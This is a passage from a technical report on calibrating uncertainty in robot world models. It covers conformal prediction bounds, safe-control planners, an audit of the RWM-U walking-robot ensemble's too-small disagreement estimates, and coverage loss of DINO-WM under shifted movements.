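4. Take a high quantile of these gaps as the bin's error bound, chosen so that the gap in one further sample stays below it with probability at least 95%.

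On test data, the bounds held slightly more often than required.

| Robot | Nominal coverage | Measured coverage | Average error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car (simulated) | 95% | 96.2% | 9.2 points |
| Cart-pole (simulated) | 95% | 96.1% | 4.1 points |
| Donkey car (physical) | 95% | 98.5% | 6.3 points |

With the racing car's average bound, a predicted 90% chance of staying on the track becomes an interval from about 81% to 99%. That may be too wide for a decision about a rare accident, because continuing could be reasonable if the chance of leaving the track is 1% but reckless if it is 19%.

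The guarantee is marginal and applies to the average forecast in a bin, not to a single forecast or a whole run, so opposite errors within a bin can cancel. Mao and colleagues also state that the guarantee is relative to the data set they divided into bins. It bounds the gap in another random sample from that data set, so it does not account for differences between the data set and the conditions the robot will meet later.

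### Conformal margins inside a planner

Two methods from 2026 build conformal sets around a dynamics model for a controller to use. The first, *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026), covers whole runs. It calibrates a learned model's error at each time step and adds the resulting margins to the set of states the model can reach under the policy. If the enlarged set contains no unsafe states, the run counts as verified up to that step.

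Scoring each run by its largest error, as in the method of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, gives every step the same margin. But errors usually grow along a run, so the last steps determine that margin. If errors at step 20 are ten times those at step 1, the margin at step 1 is about ten times wider than necessary. Ma and colleagues adopt an existing remedy, a weighted score:

s = max( w₁s₁, w₂s₂, …, w_T s_T ).

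Here s₁ to s_T are the errors at each step. The weights w are positive, add up to 1, and are optimised on separate runs to make the margins as small as possible. The margin at step t is the conformal threshold divided by wₜ, so steps with small errors get large weights and narrow margins. One threshold still covers all the steps simultaneously.

The conformal part of this guarantee is marginal. A separate probability bound accounts for the unknown distribution of starting states. Wide margins shorten the verified horizon, because a planner can rule out a collision for only as many steps as the widened sets stay clear of every obstacle. Ma and colleagues therefore train the policy both to earn reward and to lengthen this horizon. They tested the method in seven settings with cart-poles, lane following, drones and navigation, and report stronger provable safety guarantees than competing safe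 reinforcement learning methods, with high average reward. Training changes the policy, so conformal coverage of the final policy requires calibration runs that represent its behaviour.

The second method, Marques and Berenson's local calibration, covers a single step. It grows a decision tree on one part of the calibration data to group inputs with similar errors, then uses the other part to set a conformal threshold for each group. Coverage is at least 1 − α within every group, but the guarantee is marginal. At a 90% level, a group with fewer than nine calibration examples gets an infinitely large prediction set.

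Coverage within groups gives some protection against policy shift. If the robot in the earlier example had 90% coverage on rough ground and 90% on smooth ground, its overall coverage would stay at 90% however it divided its time between them. This protection can fail if the new policy changes what happens within a group, for instance by making the robot cross rough ground faster. Marques and Berenson include speed and action in their grouping, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

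Marques and Berenson calibrate their forecasts with data from environments that look like the test environment, so the robot does not need to explore each new place first. It must still have driven on some ice before it can estimate how uncertain its forecasts are on ice. The guarantee requires every ordering of the old and new transitions to be equally likely. Similar images do not ensure this, since two roads can look the same but differ in grip. In simulations of a point mass that the controller accelerates in different directions, they report that their method corrected the forecasts even in conditions the original model did not fit, and that the prediction regions remained small.

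### How much a test can confirm

A measured miss rate is an estimate. If a set misses 5 of 1,000 test runs, the observed rate is 0.5%, but the true rate could be as high as about 1.05% at 95% confidence, so the test does not confirm a 1% limit. With 23 misses in 5,000 test runs, the upper bound falls to about 0.65%, which is low enough to confirm the limit.

No experiment can check the other part of the half-cheetah guarantee, the one-in-100,000 risk of a bad calibration set. Repeating the whole procedure 100,000 times, each time with 5,000 new calibration runs, should produce at most about one failure. Confidence in the stated risk has to come from the proof and the independence of the runs. An experiment can still expose a programming error or a badly violated assumption that causes many more misses than the proof allows.

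A single result above the limit does not refute the proof. Park and colleagues also tried their method on two small regression data sets with a 10% limit and δ = 0.05. On one data set, the prediction sets missed 12.5% of test examples. They attributed this to the large δ, which allows up to one calibration set in twenty to produce prediction sets that exceed the limit. Chance in the test data could also have contributed.

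Prediction sets can also have good coverage over a whole test but miss much more often in the cases where someone acts on them. In another of Park and colleagues' experiments, the sets predicted whether hospital alarms about infants' oxygen levels were true or false, with a 2% limit on misses. The sets missed the correct label for 13 of 817 test alarms, or 1.6%, within the limit. Park and colleagues proposed silencing an alarm when its set contained only "false", and they wrote that such an alarm would be false with probability at least 1 − ε, or 98%. The guarantee does not imply this, because it averages over all alarms, including those that nobody would silence. In the test, the rule silenced 189 alarms, including all 13 misses, so 6.9% of the silenced alarms were true. A planner that moves only when its prediction set looks free of obstacles selects cases in the same way, so its miss rate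 when it moves can be several times the rate measured over all cases.

When the assumptions hold, the proof already limits the miss rate, so an experiment is mainly useful for measuring how large the sets are. No theorem predicted how much temperature scaling would shrink the half-cheetah sets, or that it would enlarge those of the image network GoogLeNet. Set size, like coverage, depends on the runs in the test. If a new policy takes the robot into states where the model's errors are larger, a set that left the planner enough room in a corridor under the old policy may fill the whole corridor.

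## Tests of released robot world models

Most of the measurements so far come from researchers who trained the models they tested. Two studies from late 2026 instead test models that another group trained and released. Singh examined a world model of a walking robot and found that its uncertainty estimates rank its errors well but are far too small. Mittal and Gupta changed only the movements on which they tested a world model of a robot arm, and the coverage of its 90% prediction sets fell to 55%.

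### A walking robot and its uncertainty penalty

*Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) introduces the walking-robot model, RWM-U. The model learns from recordings of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and predicts 45 quantities, such as joint positions and torques, 50 times a second. Five small networks each predict the next state. The forecast is the average of their predictions, and the standard deviation, σ, measures their disagreement. A policy then trains entirely inside the model on the penalized reward r − λσ.

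With the weight λ at 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards inside the model but collided or failed to walk under the real dynamics. A weight of 1.0 worked, but at 2.0 or above the robot often stood still.

To justify using σ this way, Li and colleagues plotted it against the prediction error and wrote that it "closely follows the trend". They gave no correlation coefficient or coverage figure, but they never claimed that σ was a calibrated error bar.

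Singh measured both properties on the data released with the checkpoint, which consist of ten 20-second episodes of one gait on flat ground. These yield 20 non-overlapping trajectories. In each, the model receives 32 real steps and forecasts the next 368.

### Disagreement ranks errors well

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two quantities order a set of cases, with 1 meaning the same order. The correlation between σ and the actual error was 0.90 over the first 100 forecast steps, the length of the rollouts used in policy training.

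Errors grow along a rollout, so a step counter would also rank them to some extent. Singh found that σ outperformed the counter at every forecast length of 8 steps or more. It also outperformed the size of the model's predicted movement, which requires no extra computation. On 70 shorter stretches of data, the Pearson correlation with error was 0.68 for σ and 0.40 for the predicted movement.

Disagreement was better at identifying trajectories with high error than moments of high error within a trajectory. The Pearson correlation between disagreement and error was 0.88 when both were averaged over each of the 20 trajectories. It fell to 0.42 after Singh removed the differences between trajectories and between forecast steps.

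The distinction between ranking and scale goes back to *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021), which compared six uncertainty penalties. The paper reported rank correlation and Pearson correlation separately because penalties that rank errors about equally well can have very differently distributed values.

They also checked whether the ranking holds when the policy changes. They trained policies without a penalty, picked those whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed their simulated steps in the real environment. For half-cheetah, the rank correlation of the ensemble's standard deviation was 0.82 on recorded data from other policies but 0.61 on these rollouts. For a one-legged hopper, it was 0.79 on both. All of Singh's data come from a single walking policy, so the 0.90 might be lower for a policy that has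 learned to exploit the model.

### Why the disagreement is too small

If errors were normally distributed with standard deviation σ, 68% of outcomes would fall within one σ of the forecast and 95% within two. For the released checkpoint, 16% fell within one σ at the first step. Over the first 100 steps, 4.6% fell within one σ and 9.3% within two. Singh traced this shortfall to three features of the design.

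Each of the five predictors shares 89% of its parameters with the others. The shared part, a large recurrent network called the trunk, summarises the robot's recent history, and five small output networks take this summary as input. If the summary doesn't capture the start of a slip, all five predictors miss it and agree with each other.

Singh trained five entirely separate models and compared them with ensembles whose members shared a trunk. On four held-out trajectories, one-σ coverage over 100 steps was 8.2% with a shared trunk and 15.3% with separate models. Part of the gain may have come from size, since the separate models had 3.5 times as many parameters. Separate models can also make the same error, for example when something is missing from all their training data, and their disagreement then does not reveal it.

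The second cause is how the released evaluation code forecasts several steps ahead. After each step, it averages the five networks' predictions and gives all five that average as their next input, which erases their accumulated differences. Suppose each network drifts by its own fixed amount per step, and these drifts have a standard deviation of 0.1. If each network continued from its own predictions, the standard deviation of their forecasts would be 10 after 100 steps. With averaging, it stays at 0.1, while the error of the average can keep growing.

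When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, the checkpoint's coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. Five separately trained models, each also continuing from its own predictions, reached 60% on the four held-out trajectories. Three such models reached 48% in a larger test of 20 trajectories. Separate predictions and separate training both help, but coverage stayed below 68% in all three cases.

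The third problem affects the variance that each network predicts for itself, which should capture randomness in the environment. PETS trains this variance with a likelihood, which penalizes values that are too small as well as values that are too large. RWM-U's code instead draws a random prediction from the forecast, with mean μ and standard deviation s, and penalizes its squared distance from the outcome y. On average this penalty is

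(μ − y)² + s².

The training loss is smallest at s = 0, whatever the outcome, so training pushes the predicted variance towards zero even in a noisy environment. Li and colleagues had interpreted the low predicted variance as a sign that the environment has little randomness. Singh tested the loss on artificial data whose noise level varied 25-fold. The predicted standard deviation was 22 times too small and almost constant. With a likelihood loss, the typical predicted standard deviation was about right.

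The penalty uses only the disagreement between networks, so the collapsed variance does not directly make σ too small. In Singh's tests, switching separately trained models to the likelihood loss did not measurably improve the coverage of their disagreement. But a user cannot widen the error bars by adding the networks' own variance, because it has collapsed to less than a thousandth of the error in the released checkpoint.

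The loss seems unusual. Singh found ten other public code repositories with the same kind of variance output, and only one offered this loss, as an option.

### Why one correction factor is not enough

Restoring 68% coverage requires multiplying σ by 6.6 at one step but by 42 over all 368 steps. Singh therefore compared a single factor, fitted at one step, with a separate factor for each forecast length. He fitted both on nine episodes and tested them on the tenth, repeating this until each episode had served as the test. The table gives the resulting coverage, with each row pooling all steps up to the stated length.

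| Forecast steps | One σ, original | One σ, single factor | One σ, factor for each length | Two σ, factor for each length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 69% | 69% | 86% |
| 8 | 10% | 51% | 68% | 85% |
| 32 | 7% | 37% | 68% | 85% |
| 100 | 5% | 27% | 68% | 84% |
| 368 | 4% | 21% | 68% | 84% |
| Target | 68% | 68% | 68% | 95% |

Separate factors restored one-σ coverage at every length, but two-σ coverage stayed about ten percentage points too low. The errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution, so doubling an interval that contains 68% of them gives one that contains less than 95%.

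Fitting the 95% level directly would avoid assuming a normal distribution. However, split conformal prediction needs at least 19 calibration examples for a finite 95% threshold, and this data set has only ten if each episode counts as one example.

The success at one σ may also depend on the model having been trained on these episodes. The release does not record which data the checkpoint was trained on. The checkpoint's one-step error is almost the same on different parts of the data, which is consistent with training on all of them or none.

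Singh therefore repeated the test with new models and episodes those models had never seen. Each of the 180 tests applied one factor to one held-out unit at one forecast length. Coverage was within ten points of the target in only 72 of them. The pooled figure over 100 steps, 67%, looked right because tests with too much coverage offset tests with too little. Factors fitted on one model also failed on another, so every new model needs its own factors.

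### When ranking is enough

The σ in a penalty does not need the correct scale if λ is tuned, and correcting σ without retuning λ could do harm. Li and colleagues found λ = 1.0 by trial, using the uncorrected σ. Multiplying σ by 6.6 without changing λ would have the same effect as raising λ to 6.6, and the robot already stood still at λ = 2.0.

A constant λ cannot account for a factor that grows with forecast length. Whether this matters depends on the penalty's purpose. In MOPO, the 2020 method on which RWM-U's penalty is based, the penalty is meant to bound the error of each step from the state the policy has reached, not the error accumulated since the start. Singh also found that applying the separate factors did not change the order of the cumulative penalties. Applying them could still change the policy, because training weighs the penalty against the reward.

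Even with the right ranking and a tuned λ, a penalty may not work well. Lu and colleagues tried both the ensemble's standard deviation and its variance as penalties. The two rank errors almost identically, but a transition with three times the standard deviation of another has nine times the variance, so no constant λ can turn one penalty into the other. Variance gave significant gains on half-cheetah but never gave high performance on the hopper.

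The best λ in their search ranged from 0.21 to 39, depending on the task, the recorded data and the type of penalty. Tuning λ together with the penalty type, rollout length and number of models nearly doubled the average score, from 34 to 65. Such tuning normally requires running candidate policies in the real environment, which offline reinforcement learning is supposed to avoid.

A safety margin needs a correctly scaled σ from the start. Suppose a controller keeps each predicted quantity two σ away from a limit, on the assumption that errors exceed two σ 5% of the time. With RWM-U's original σ, errors over the first 100 steps exceed two σ about 91% of the time. A designer could widen the margin by trial and error, but a real robot may fall in each failed trial.

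An alarm is an intermediate case because it needs only a score that ranks situations by risk and calibration data to choose the cutoff, as with the PAC threshold rule. Lu and colleagues tested how well penalties detect the largest model errors. For the worst 1% of errors, the ensemble's standard deviation had an AUC of 0.93, meaning a 93% chance of ranking a randomly chosen large error above a randomly chosen smaller one. Its average precision, roughly the share of alarms that are genuine averaged over different cutoffs, was only 0.25, because even a good ranking produces many false alarms when large errors are rare.

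In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) give an example where the size of the uncertainty directly affects the action. A robot arm has to slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, and the result depends on things the camera cannot see, such as how much oil is on the spatula. Their method considers a set of plausible next states around the model's forecast and chooses the action with the best worst case. The robot overlooks possible failures if this set is too small, and every action looks dangerous if it is too large.

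The method uses conformal prediction to set the size. In tests on a real robot arm, the failure rate fell from 44% to 13% when the method was used as a safety filter to override risky commands. The method also searches for worst cases and excludes implausible states, so this result does not show how much the calibration contributed.

### A robot arm tested on different movements

Mittal and Gupta tested prediction sets on a released version of DINO-WM, a world model that predicts a numerical summary of a camera image, called its features, instead of the image itself. The model takes two camera frames and the arm's movements as input. The prediction error is the root-mean-square difference between the predicted features and those of the next real frame.

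The data were 192 one-step transitions from 15 episodes in which a real Franka arm picked up, pushed or folded objects. Mittal and Gupta ranked the transitions by how far the arm moved, from g = −1 for the smallest movement to g = 1 for the largest. They drew calibration examples with probability proportional to e^(−τg) and test examples with probability proportional to e^(τg). At τ = 0, the two distributions are the same. At τ = 1.5, the largest movements are about 20 times as common in the test set as in the calibration set, and the smallest are about one-twentieth as common.

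The model predicts large movements less accurately, with a correlation of 0.80 between g and the prediction error. A calibration set full of small movements therefore gives a threshold that is too low for the test. To correct this, Mittal and Gupta used weighted conformal prediction and estimated the weights with a classifier. The table gives results for 90% sets, averaged over 50 repetitions with 500 calibration draws each.

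| Shift τ | Coverage, ordinary | Coverage, reweighted | Effective sample size | Coverage, weights capped at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 | 90.3% |
| 0.5 | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 | 90.6% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 | 90.8% |
| 1.5 | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 | 83.8% |

Reweighting restored the coverage without any change to the model. It also reduced the effective sample size, since a few large movements carried most of the weight. Capping the weights at 5 raised the effective sample size from 73 to 125 under the strongest shift, but it also gave large movements too little weight, and coverage fell to 83.8%.

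The correction also needs enough calibration draws. With 100 draws instead of 500, one of the largest movements would have about 17% of the total weight, which is too much for the 90% set to be finite.

The shift was artificial, which made it much easier to correct. It depended on a single known feature, the classifier received exactly that feature, and the formula for the shift matched the type of classifier. Every transition also remained possible under both distributions. In practice, a new policy could take the arm to positions it has never visited, and nobody would know in advance which features of those positions affect the error.

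The calibration and test draws also came from the same 192 transitions, so the experiment tests the reweighting but not how well the sets work on new recordings. It still shows, on real robot data, how much coverage a model can lose when only its inputs shift.

### What developers and auditors report

Evidence about ranking is easier to find than coverage figures. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) presents a video model that marks the uncertain parts of a predicted scene. When the model wrongly showed a carrot in a robot's gripper, it marked that region as uncertain. The paper also notes that a calibrated model's confidence should fall as its error rises. This tests only ranking, so a model could pass even if all its errors were ten times larger than it predicted.

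*Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (2026) is more explicit about sample size. Its method predicts how many steps a model's error will stay within a chosen limit. The prediction was never too long in 50 separate audits, which puts the failure rate below 5.8% with 95% confidence. The paper also reports 86 successful checks at a finer level. Treating these as independent would lower the bound to about 3.4%, but the paper does not do this because checks within one audit are related.

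Averages over a whole test can hide local failures, as in Singh's test on unseen episodes. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026), which studies models that build 3D scenes from images, measures coverage separately in each held-out scene and reports the share of scenes whose coverage is within five points of the target. The same measure would suit world models, with episodes in place of scenes.

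*EgoOddball* (2026) examined released detectors that warn when a robot is about to fail. One family of detectors sets its alarm threshold from a limited number of successful episodes, so a different set of episodes would give a different threshold. Accounting for this uncertainty widened 122 of 132 error ranges. The released data did not allow the same check for two other detectors, FIPER and SAFE.

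Singh ran into similar gaps with RWM-U. The release does not record the checkpoint's training data, so no one can test the checkpoint on episodes known to be outside that data. The data also omit the robot's commanded walking speed, which the reward depends on, so Singh could not compare the penalty with the model's error in predicted return. The released evaluation code gives the model the previous step's action instead of the current one, which raises the one-step error by 55%. Singh corrected the timing before measuring coverage.

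The audit provides limited evidence about robots in use because it covers only one robot with one gait over ten episodes, and Singh trained no policy. It also did not test how the release simulates experience for policy training, where each simulated robot follows a single network instead of the networks' average. The 4.6% coverage over 100 steps therefore applies to the evaluation code, and coverage during policy training could differ.

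*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, stresses that accurate predictions alone do not make a system safe. Its overview table lists one representative work for each type of safety research. The work listed for evaluating a world model's data, state and predictions is the 2019 paper by Malik and colleagues.
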